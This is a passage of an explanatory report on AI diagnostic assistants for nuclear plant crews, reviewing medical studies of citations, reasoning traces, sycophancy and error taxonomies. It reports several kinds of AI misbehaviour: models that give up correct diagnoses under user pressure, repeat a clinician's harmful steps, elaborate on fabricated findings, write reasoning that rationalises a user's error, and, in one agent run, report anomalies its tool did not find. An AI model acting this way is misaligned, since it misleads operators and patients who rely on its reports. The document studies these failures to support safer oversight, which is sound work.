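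GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, so part of the gain may come from better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4 was right, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

The result for the list matters for plants because listing possible causes seems like the cautious way to present a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. In the masked tube rupture, an assistant might list five reasonable causes of falling steam pressure without including a ruptured tube.

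### Citations and the CORA study

Citations ought to help people catch errors better than explanations do, because the cited text exists independently of the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed test of this with doctors. They built CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, checks whether it has found enough evidence, and searches again up to twice if it has not. In the study with doctors, the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout then gave them only its chosen answer and the passages it had used, with no explanation.

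The 46 doctors, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, a doctor first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with relevant sentences highlighted. The doctor marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original choice. The study invitation did not disclose that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

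Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. Because they had committed to an answer first, the researchers could calculate both reliance ratios, which the trial in Pakistan could not. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance 64.6%. Each doctor's own judgement of the citations splits those averages sharply:

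| Situation | What the doctor did | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | Switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | Gave up the right answer | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The bottom row shows 17 harmful reversals, while the paired before-and-after table in the same paper shows 23. Chanda and colleagues do not explain the difference.

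The gap between 8% and 65% doesn't show that supportive-looking passages caused doctors to abandon right answers. The doctors judged support for themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and nobody assigned good or bad citations at random. A doctor who was already unsure, or whom CORA's choice had already swayed, may have read an ambiguous passage as support. Every doctor also saw citations, so the study doesn't show whether answers without them would have misled doctors more or less. Some of the overall gain may come from taking a second look at the question. The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions.

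It was reasonable to trust a citation that seemed to support the answer. On the 192 questions that three doctors each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority saw support and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Used as an alarm for wrong answers, the lack of a supporting citation would flag 13 of the 24 wrong answers and 25 of the 168 right ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, better than the 0.5 for hedging words but far below the 4 for the pump's vibration alarm. For the other 11 wrong answers, most raters accepted the cited passages as support.

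Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, so these passages must have matched the topic without supporting the answer. That is probably true of most of them, but it assumes that the exam keys are right. A current guideline can contradict an old exam question, in which case a doctor who followed the guideline would count as misled. Chanda and colleagues also cite an experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in an answer even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when support is weak.

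The counts in the reliance analysis also imply that CORA was wrong on about 20% of the questions a doctor had answered wrongly alone, compared with about 9% of those the doctor had answered correctly. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 of the 736 decisions, but both were wrong in 44. Each doctor answered before seeing CORA's answer, and CORA never saw the doctor's, so the overlap could arise just because some questions were hard for both.

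The study probably makes people's use of citations look better than it is at work. The doctors had to rate every passage, whereas the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened no links on about three quarters of the questions that had them. The questions also came from the 45% of the pool for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient. For an unusual plant event, an assistant is likely to find too little evidence.

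### Reasoning traces

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell from a reasoning trace how a model reached its answer. They took traces that two open models had written for simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they concluded that it had depended on the deleted one. Eighty readers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

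In one example, a problem gives the length of a runner's sprints, and the trace later repeats that each sprint is 60 metres. A remark about breaking the problem down step by step influenced that statement, though most people would guess that it depended on the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres. The method is limited because it measures what changes the next sentence, and the models may well have reached the right total without the deleted text. *AI Consilium* cites a related 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, who found that a model's stated reasoning can justify a decision after the fact without mentioning the information that drove it.

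Operators can check the steps in a reasoning trace on their merits, because a valid argument is still valid if the model reached its answer some other way. But they can be misled if they use the trace to infer which information affected the answer. A trace may mention the radiation readings even if those readings had no effect on the diagnosis.

Checking the steps on their merits works only if readers notice bad ones. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, a model's verdict and its reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning clean and planted one kind of flaw in the rest. They asked directly whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error:

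| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | d′ against clean reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 1.4 |
| Left-out content | 39.4% | 0.7 |

Readers found contradictions fairly well, although nearly a third missed them despite the direct question. They found it much harder to notice missing content. Some may not have regarded a missing premise as an "error", but an operator could well take the same view. Missing content was also the most frequent flaw when Park and colleagues profiled unaltered reasoning from six models. A confident tone also lowered detection, without changing how much people said they trusted the system.

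People who agreed with the verdict reported fewer errors, and Park and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement discourages scrutiny. But participants answered the question about errors before the one about agreement, so finding an error may have made them agree less. Only Park and colleagues' explanation predicts that a crew that already believes in a steam line break will read a reasoning trace less carefully when it supports that diagnosis.

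The layout of a reasoning trace also affects how well readers find errors. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people GPT-5's work on the same problem in six formats, some with a planted error. Readers located the faulty step in 95.5% of plain step-by-step traces, but in only 57.1% of traces where GPT-5 wrote a plan first and then carried it out. Yet the format with a plan got the most votes for overall preference, 26% to 22%. A plant that chose its assistant's display based on operators' preferences could easily pick one that makes errors harder to find.

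Readers also raised more false alarms on correct traces in some of the structured formats, up to 20.8% against 7.7% for plain steps. The gap is weak evidence because each person judged only one trace per format, so the percentages probably represent five people out of 24 and two out of 26. Readers could also compare six versions of the same solution, which made a planted error easier to spot than it would be in a single answer.

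### Cheap checks that always pass

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, come closest to directly testing whether people catch more errors when checking takes less effort. They asked 125 people to each check ten worked solutions to school maths problems and name the faulty step if there was one. One group read ordinary text, and three others used interactive layouts of the same reasoning, including a diagram with a node for every quantity. The diagram raised the detection rate from 73.5% to 85.6% and cut the average time from 64.7 to 57.9 seconds.

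The researchers did not time anyone solving the problems unaided, and an adult may need less than a minute for a school problem. The result supports the claim that people catch more errors when checking is quicker, but it leaves open whether checking was quicker than solving. The participants also had more reason than usual to look for errors, because 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained a planted one.

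School maths has another advantage that medical citations lack. A wrong answer usually contains a wrong step, and the reader can test each step separately. The doctors using CORA had a quick check, which they had to do every time, and the researchers expected the whole session of 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes. The doctors still gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases, which the effort of checking alone does not predict. A passage can be accurate and concern the right disease, yet contain nothing that decides between two answers. The doctor's check then passes whether CORA is right or wrong, and h in the formula is close to zero.

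The crew in the masked tube rupture would be in the same position. Suppose the assistant diagnoses a steam line break, explains that steam pressure fell, the isolation valves closed and the radiation indications show nothing unusual, and cites the plant's procedure for that fault. The crew could confirm all of this in a minute, because the break is real, the procedure is genuine and nobody knows that the radiation indications have failed. But the answer omits the tube rupture, and omissions were the errors that Park and colleagues' readers most often missed.

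A more useful explanation would tell the crew what they should see if the diagnosis were wrong, such as a level that keeps rising in one generator with no feedwater to account for it, so that they could check for it. None of these experiments tested this with operators, and the extra observation would take time. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar aid for medicine, a display that shows whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject. Someone would have to show that software can tell the two apart, since the doctors in their study often could not.

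They also propose an experiment that their own study could not replace. Researchers would show people right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, a passage that only matches the topic, a passage that contradicts the answer, or no passage. A simulator team could run the same experiment with pages from the plant's own procedures to estimate h for licensed operators.

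## What happens when the assistant agrees with an operator's mistaken diagnosis?

The crew in the masked tube rupture has good reason to believe in a steam line break. If the crew tells the assistant this and the assistant agrees, the crew seems to have a second opinion and may stop looking for a ruptured tube. The value of that agreement depends on how often the assistant also agrees with wrong diagnoses.

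### Fixation and the newcomer

The best-known case of fixation on a mistaken diagnosis is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened as designed and then stuck open. The crew concluded that it had closed because a light on the panel went out, but the light showed only the electrical signal to the valve, not its position. The water level was high in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, so the crew thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The pipe behind the valve was hot, but they attributed that to a small leak they already knew about. More than two hours later, when the core was already overheating, a supervisor arriving for the next shift noticed the pipe's temperature, and the crew closed a backup valve.

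The crew had an innocent explanation for each sign of trouble. In 1990, Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three forms of this kind of error. People may hold to one diagnosis whatever the evidence, consider every diagnosis except the right one, or insist that nothing is wrong. More data doesn't necessarily help, because the operator interprets each new reading in light of the existing diagnosis.

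The usual remedy is to consult someone who hasn't yet adopted that diagnosis. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required American plants to have a shift technical advisor, an engineer who stands back from the controls and assesses the situation independently. Doctors ask for second opinions for similar reasons. *AI Consilium* cites work by Payne, Meyer and their colleagues in which a repeat expert review sometimes changed the diagnosis or the treatment, although it wasn't always clear which opinion was better.

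Human reliability analysis (HRA) gives less credit to a second person who shares the first one's view. SPAR-H has formulas for how much one failure raises the probability of the next. If an advisor working independently would miss the true cause 5% of the time, the probability that it also misses the cause after the operator has is 9.75% with low dependence, 52.5% with high dependence and 100% with complete dependence. The analyst chooses the level based on whether the same crew is acting, how close together the tasks are in time and place, and whether new cues have appeared. An assistant that works only from the crew's typed account has no new cues, so an analyst would have to assume a high level of dependence.

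### What agreement is worth

Suppose an operator's diagnosis is right with probability 0.7, and the assistant confirms right diagnoses 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, with *b* for the share of wrong diagnoses that the assistant also confirms, the probability that the operator is right after the assistant agrees is:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times b}$$

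The table compares a fairly independent assistant with an agreeable one, using invented rates and 100 diagnoses:

| | Confirms 20% of wrong diagnoses | Confirms 70% of wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses confirmed | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong diagnoses confirmed | 6 | 21 |
| Probability the operator is right after agreement | 63/69 = 0.91 | 63/84 = 0.75 |
| Wrong diagnoses questioned | 24 | 9 |
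| Probability the operator is right after disagreement | 7/31 = 0.23 | 7/16 = 0.44 |

If a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being correct before the operator consults the assistant, an operator who thinks the assistant judges independently will be 91% sure of it after the assistant agrees. If the assistant in fact tends to agree with operators, the probability is only 75%. An assistant that agreed with everything would leave it at 70%.

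The operator's false confidence can also cut checking short. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a check has a 70% chance of catching an error and that the loss is an hour. Under that section's rule, an operator who believes the diagnosis has a 9% chance of being wrong should spend up to about 3.7 minutes checking it. At the true 25%, the limit is 10.5 minutes. Even a perfectly rational operator may stop too early, because the assistant's reply doesn't show how often it confirms wrong diagnoses. To learn that from experience, an operator would have to find out later which of the confirmed diagnoses were wrong.

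### Why models agree

Developers train most assistants partly on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices, and the developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. In the usual formula, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores *r*:

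$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose raters pick the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. In log-odds, agreeing gets a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If the raters can't easily check the facts and pick the correct answer only 52% of the time, correctness gets a bonus of 0.08. If the bonuses add up, a wrong answer that agrees outscores a right one that doesn't, and training pushes the assistant towards it. These numbers are invented, but *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reports the pattern in real preference data. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

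Training on preferences is probably not the only reason an assistant agrees with a mistaken diagnosis. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) lists other possible causes. A model may treat a request for help as a request for supporting examples, or may continue the text consistently with what the user has written. A crew that types "we have a steam line break" makes the model more likely to write about steam line breaks, whether or not any rater rewarded flattery. Training a model to stop praising its users might not remove this effect.

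### How often models give way

Published rates of sycophancy range from a few per cent to nearly all cases, partly because researchers count different things. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged the answers that three models of the GPT-4o generation gave to mathematics and medical questions. They classed 58% of responses as sycophantic, a figure *SycoEval-EM* (2026) repeats. But a model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in only 15% of cases. Most of the rest of the 58% were changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which a crew would want if its diagnosis were right.

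According to Batista and Griffiths, Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that a plain statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 64% of the time on average. Averages for the seven model families ranged from 47% to 95%. A preprint from May 2026, *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, reports only 7.1% sycophantic responses from five newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But the researchers chose treatment questions with a unanimous correct answer, and the figure averages over vulnerable and authoritative personas, so it is a poor guide to how often models would agree with a professional's plausible but wrong diagnosis.

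Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested that situation with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran each case 20 times through 21 versions of eight models. Each model first diagnosed the case alone, then received it again with a simulated clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. In the misleading version of the notes, the clinician's list of possible diagnoses left out the true one, much as a crew that had settled on a steam line break would leave the ruptured tube off its list.

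With the misleading notes, the models included the true diagnosis in their lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and GPT-5 without reasoning lost 10.4, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The notes also proposed next steps that could harm the patient. In at least one of the 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps clinicians had rated potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. The models may have suggested some of these steps without the notes. Expert notes, which did include the true diagnosis, added 20.4 points on average, although some of this gain came from copying.

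Lopez and colleagues call this content steering. They distinguish it from open agreement because the clinician's ideas can appear in the model's supposedly independent list even if the model never writes "you're right." A crew could read such a list as confirmation without noticing that the ideas in it came from the crew.

They then argued with the models. After a model had chosen a diagnosis, the simulated clinician argued for the correct one or for a plausible wrong one. The first two columns of figures show how often the models switched. The last column applies Bayes' rule to a clinician who has a 50% chance of being right when the argument starts:

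| Model | Wrong, switched to the right diagnosis | Right, switched to the wrong diagnosis | Chance that the clinician is right if the model switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | Nearly 100% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 80B, instruct version | 94% | 75% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26% | 6% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 80B, thinking version | 12% | 7% | 0.64 |

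When GPT-4o gives in to a clinician's argument, the clinician learns almost nothing about whether the diagnosis is right. The same would be true of AMIE's withdrawal of a fabricated finding in the cardiology trial if AMIE gave in as easily. GPT-5 with reasoning gave in far less often, so its agreement meant more, but it also rejected the right diagnosis about three times in four.

Whether the clinician gave reasons also mattered, with opposite effects in different models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one (46%) than when the clinician merely stated it (17%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often with reasons (43%) than without (74%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that this model may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, but they didn't test this. Control-room crews are trained to be brief, so a plant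 would need to test its own model with short statements.

Studies disagree about whether more reasoning helps a model resist a user's mistaken suggestion. In these tests it helped GPT-5 and Qwen3 but made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) report in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* that the reasoning traces of "thinking" models often rationalised a user's wrong suggestion when it came with authority. Both findings can be true of different models. A crew that read such a trace would see a step-by-step defence of its own mistake.

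The user's mistake can also be a false observation rather than a false diagnosis. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, gave models clinical cases containing an invented detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* describes 300 such queries to six chatbots, with invented details such as a non-existent blood test, "serum neurostatin". The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. This differs from agreeing with an opinion, because a doctor reading the reply may not know which detail was false. Similarly, a plant operator might misread a gauge and get back an explanation of the reading.

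A model can also agree with a mistaken diagnosis from a user who is not a professional. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient's belief in an invented "Vorliera syndrome" displaced a model's correct top diagnosis within one turn.

### Doctors before and after the assistant

Researchers scripted what the simulated clinicians said in these tests. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied 70 American doctors, almost all in internal medicine, who used an assistant built on GPT-4. The doctors had an hour for up to six of the written cases that Goh and colleagues had used. In one group, 27 doctors saw the assistant's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors answered alone, pasted the case and their answers into the assistant, read its reply, and then kept or revised their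 answers. The assistant also compared the two analyses.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, without the assistant | 75% |
| Assistant as second opinion | 82% |
| Assistant as first opinion | 85% |
| Assistant alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between the two orders was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that affect a patient most, the first-opinion group did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16). Some of the gain from a second opinion may come from reconsidering the case, because the 75% baseline comes from the same doctors' first attempts.

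In the second-opinion group, scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of the total). A fall could mean that the assistant argued a doctor out of a good answer or encouraged a poor one. Everett and colleagues don't distinguish between the two.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint, examines whether doctors' answers influenced the assistant. The assistant had been instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's input, but the transcripts showed signs that it hadn't always done so. The researchers then compared 29 cases in which the assistant had seen the doctor's answers with 29 in which it hadn't. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the assistant's list in 48% of cases when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

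This check was done after the trial on a small sample, and the 3% is one case out of 29, but the difference is still too large to put down to chance. Lopez and colleagues later ran the trial's data through GPT-4o. When the model was given the doctor's diagnoses, the share of runs that repeated at least three of them rose from 8% to 79%. Neither analysis shows how often the repeated diagnoses were wrong. Many were probably reasonable, since the doctors scored 75% unaided, and the assistant listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat the doctor's three and still include better ones.

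In both groups, nearly all the doctors agreed that the assistant's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own lists of diagnoses (96% and 97%). The second-opinion doctors were more likely than the other group to skip any discussion with the assistant beyond the required input (33% against 11%). Perhaps they had already done most of the thinking, or perhaps a list that included their own diagnoses left them with little to ask.

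### What agreement does to a person's search

Batista and Griffiths ask how an agreeable assistant would affect a perfectly rational person. In their model, someone has seen some initial evidence *d₀* and picks a hypothesis *h\** in proportion to its probability. The chatbot then supplies a new example *d₁* of the kind one would expect if *h\** were true. The person takes the example for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over all such people, the probability of any hypothesis stays where it was:

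$$E\big[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Agreement from an assistant can make crews surer of their diagnoses without teaching them anything about the plant. Suppose, in a hypothetical plant, the evidence makes a steam line break 70% likely and a tube rupture 30% likely, and 70% of crews name the break. The assistant usually answers with an observation that fits the crew's diagnosis, so the observation points to a break 80% of the time if the crew named a break and 20% of the time if it named a rupture. On average, crews that named the break go from 70% to 80% sure of it, and crews that named the rupture go from 30% to 52% sure of it. Average confidence in the break across all crews is still 70%. This can happen even if no crew is biased or lazy, because the crews are wrong about where the observations come from.

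To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and gave each the numbers 2-4-6. Participants had to guess the rule behind them, which was simply "even numbers". Over three rounds they told a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence that obeyed the rule. The versions of the chatbot chose the sequences differently:

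| How the chatbot chose the next sequence | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot did no better than the one told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth version was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule. None of the chatbots had to state anything false. For example, someone who guessed "goes up by two" saw 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the true rule.

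The task was abstract and took about five minutes, and wrong guesses had no consequences. Of the participants who saw random sequences, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. This uneven dropout could exaggerate the difference in confidence a little, but can hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

There is less evidence on whether people stop looking elsewhere. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky in which people typed search terms that reflected what they already believed, such as "caffeine health risks", and did not notice or correct for the slant. They also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their attitudes, and people rated the sycophantic replies as better. Operators' preferences are therefore a poor guide here, as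 they were for the layout of reasoning traces.

The idea that an assistant's agreement makes an operator hold a mistaken diagnosis longer, called amplified fixation, is an inference from separate findings. Studies have shown that real doctors' answers changed what an assistant told them, and that chatbots that supplied confirming examples left lay people more confident and less often right. None of these studies followed professionals who started with a wrong diagnosis, received agreement, and then had the chance to change their minds. The second-opinion half of Everett's trial recorded each doctor's first answer, the assistant's list and the final answer, which is enough for a first look. Counting how often doctors abandoned a wrong diagnosis when the assistant repeated it, and how often when it didn't, would take little work, though few cases might qualify.

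### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is for operators to ask the assistant for its diagnosis before sharing their own. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that yield easily to the user's opinion. The assistant's diagnosis is then independent of the operator's, but the operator reads it before forming one and may adopt it. Everett and colleagues warn that operators and assistants can influence each other in both of these ways.

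Software could avoid both by recording the operator's diagnosis and sending the assistant only the facts of the case. The dermatology study worked this way, so a doctor's wrong diagnosis could not have influenced CORA's answer. But writing an answer first took extra time in Everett's trial. After the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the second-opinion doctors spent about 90 seconds longer per case than the others.

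*Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes Peter Wason's 1960 study, which introduced the 2-4-6 task. Among his 29 participants, those who tried more sequences that contradicted their guess found the rule sooner and more often. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, the discovery rate was 14.1% with contradicting sequences and 5.9% with the default chatbot, but random sequences led to twice as many discoveries as contradicting ones. A crew may therefore gain more from seeing all the main readings in a fixed order than from asking the assistant to argue against its diagnosis.

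Some models do better when the operator states doubts. Lopez and colleagues added a line beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's notes. GPT-5 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash then included the true diagnosis about as often as when working alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so slightly more often. Expert notes still helped. But the line did little to return the true diagnosis to the top of GPT-5's and Gemini's lists, and GPT-5 still repeated potentially fatal steps. A fixated operator doesn't feel doubt, so the software would have to add the line every time.

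A general warning about false information has a similar, partial effect. In the study by Omar and colleagues, a cautionary prompt cut the average share of replies that elaborated on the invented detail from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's share from 53% to 23%.

Lopez and colleagues also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. The average share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, but the filter also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps that experts had proposed. Running a model 20 times also takes computing capacity that a plant may not have on site.

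None of these remedies supplies information that the operator leaves out of the question. If the crew doesn't mention the rising level in one generator, the assistant could reach the same mistaken diagnosis even if it isn't sycophantic. Connecting the assistant to the plant's sensors would at least supply that reading.

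## How can an assistant's errors be classified so that a reliability analyst can use them?

An assistant connected to the plant's sensors would receive the water level in every steam generator, but it could still name the wrong generator, invent a procedure step or reply too late. Developers often sum up such failures in a single accuracy figure, which is of little use to a reliability analyst because a human error probability depends on which wrong action an error leads to and whether the crew notices in time.

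Take two invented assistants that each get 5 answers in 100 wrong. The first invents a procedure step four times and names the wrong generator once, and the second does the reverse. Suppose crews notice 90% of the invented steps, because the real procedure is open in front of them, but only 40% of the wrong generators. An assistant then adds this much to the probability of a given human failure event:

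$$\sum_i e_i\,(1 - n_i)$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the rate of each type of error that leads to the event, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the crew notices that type in time. For the event "crew isolates the wrong generator", the first assistant adds 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 and the second adds 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024. The two assistants are equally accurate, but the second contributes four times as much to this event.

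Published error rates are also hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries written by language models, cites fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of this spread comes from differing definitions. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found no agreed meaning for "hallucination". Some researchers count only invented content, while others include factual mistakes, faulty reasoning or false citations. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries written by language models, only one of which analysed how the errors might harm patients.

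### What existing taxonomies sort by

Most taxonomies of language-model error describe the text. *HalluPeer* (2026), which covers machine-written reviews of scientific papers, has nine broad categories, including wrong numbers, wrong names, false attributions and exaggeration. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) has five broad types and 22 narrow ones. Its annotators label separate passages because one answer can combine, say, a wrong name with an invented source. This suits human reliability analysis because two errors in one answer can lead to two different actions. But neither paper has a broad category for content that the model left out.

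*Halluscoring 2026* (2026) counts an unsupported claim as a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact. If the model expresses uncertainty, the same mistake counts as an ordinary error. An HRA analyst would have to count both, because a crew can also act on a hedged error such as "I think it's generator A".

Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, sort errors by how much a reader has to see to recognise them. They studied teams of language-model agents that handle industrial maintenance tasks, and their five types are:

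- Factual errors contradict the data at one step, so that step is enough to reveal them.
- Referential errors cite an earlier result or piece of equipment that never appeared, so a reader needs the history.
- Logical errors draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, and a reader needs the history for these too.
- Procedural errors skip, reorder or invent a required step, or claim to have finished one. A reader has to know the prescribed procedure.
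- Scope errors occur when an agent does something outside its role, so a reader has to know the roles.

An analyst can use this list to work out what an operator's display must contain. In one logged run, the task was to find anomalies in a chiller's water flow. The detection tool returned nothing, but the agent that wrote the summary reported anomalies. Anyone who read only the final answer would have had no reason to doubt it. Human reviewers found at least one error in 153 of 224 runs, and nearly half of those runs contained more than one type of error.

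*InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for assistants that process images as well as text, sorts errors into six categories. One covers timing errors, where the assistant speaks at the wrong time or stays silent when the user needs help. It gives each failed run one label, for the earliest mistake that meaningfully caused the failure. That helps a developer who wants to repair the model, but a reliability analyst usually cares more about the mistake the operator acted on, which may come later.

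### Invented and left-out content in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, also rated what each error could do to a patient. They collected 450 notes on primary-care consultations from 18 experiments, most of which varied the instructions given to a 2023 version of GPT-4. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript, sentence by sentence in both directions, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

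| | Fabricated | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The two percentages in the second row have different denominators, so their ratio means little. Asgari and colleagues conclude that a fabrication is more likely than an omission to cause harm, which is true of a single error. But the last row, calculated from their counts, shows that the average note contained more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications. An analyst needs the rate per note because a clinician uses a whole note at a time.

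Of the 191 fabricated sentences, 82 contained invented information, 56 reversed a fact, 33 mixed in an unrelated topic and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. Asgari and colleagues worry most about the reversals, because a reader without the full consultation may not be able to tell which version is true. In a plant, the equivalent error would be describing an open valve as closed.

The 1.47% is an average over many set-ups, whose error counts varied greatly. When the researchers had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing, major fabrications in 25 notes rose from 4 to 25. Changes to another set-up cut major omissions from 61 to none. An error profile therefore applies only to the exact set-up that produced it. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first set of instructions.

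Other clinical studies found a different mix of errors. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, staff at a Japanese hospital used the same severity classes and found 19 fabrications, 10 of them major, but only one omission. Twelve of the fabrications mixed up contexts, and none reversed a fact. Omissions made up 76% of the errors in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, a comparison of five products that write notes from recorded consultations. An analyst therefore can't assume that the proportions found for one assistant apply to another.

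The severity ratings are also based on the assumption that nobody catches the error, so they don't measure *n<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that somebody does. That chance may be low for omissions, since Park and colleagues' readers often failed to notice them.

### Three proposed failure events

Michael Hildebrandt (2026), in *Nuclear AI Wiki*, starts from what the operator does. The wiki condenses six reports that he wrote at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, and *Report 5* concerns HRA. On the page *Human Reliability Analysis* he proposes three new human failure events:

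- The operator acts on a wrong recommendation.
- The operator rejects right advice.
- The operator accepts fabricated information as fact.

He attaches no measured probabilities to them, because as of April 2026 nobody had measured how operators respond to such advice in nuclear work.

The first two events come from a tree on the wiki's page *PSA Integration* (PSA is another name for probabilistic risk assessment). In this tree, the advice is right or wrong and the operator follows or overrides it, which gives four outcomes. The tree has no branch for an unnoticed fabrication, and it is doubtful whether that is a separate event.

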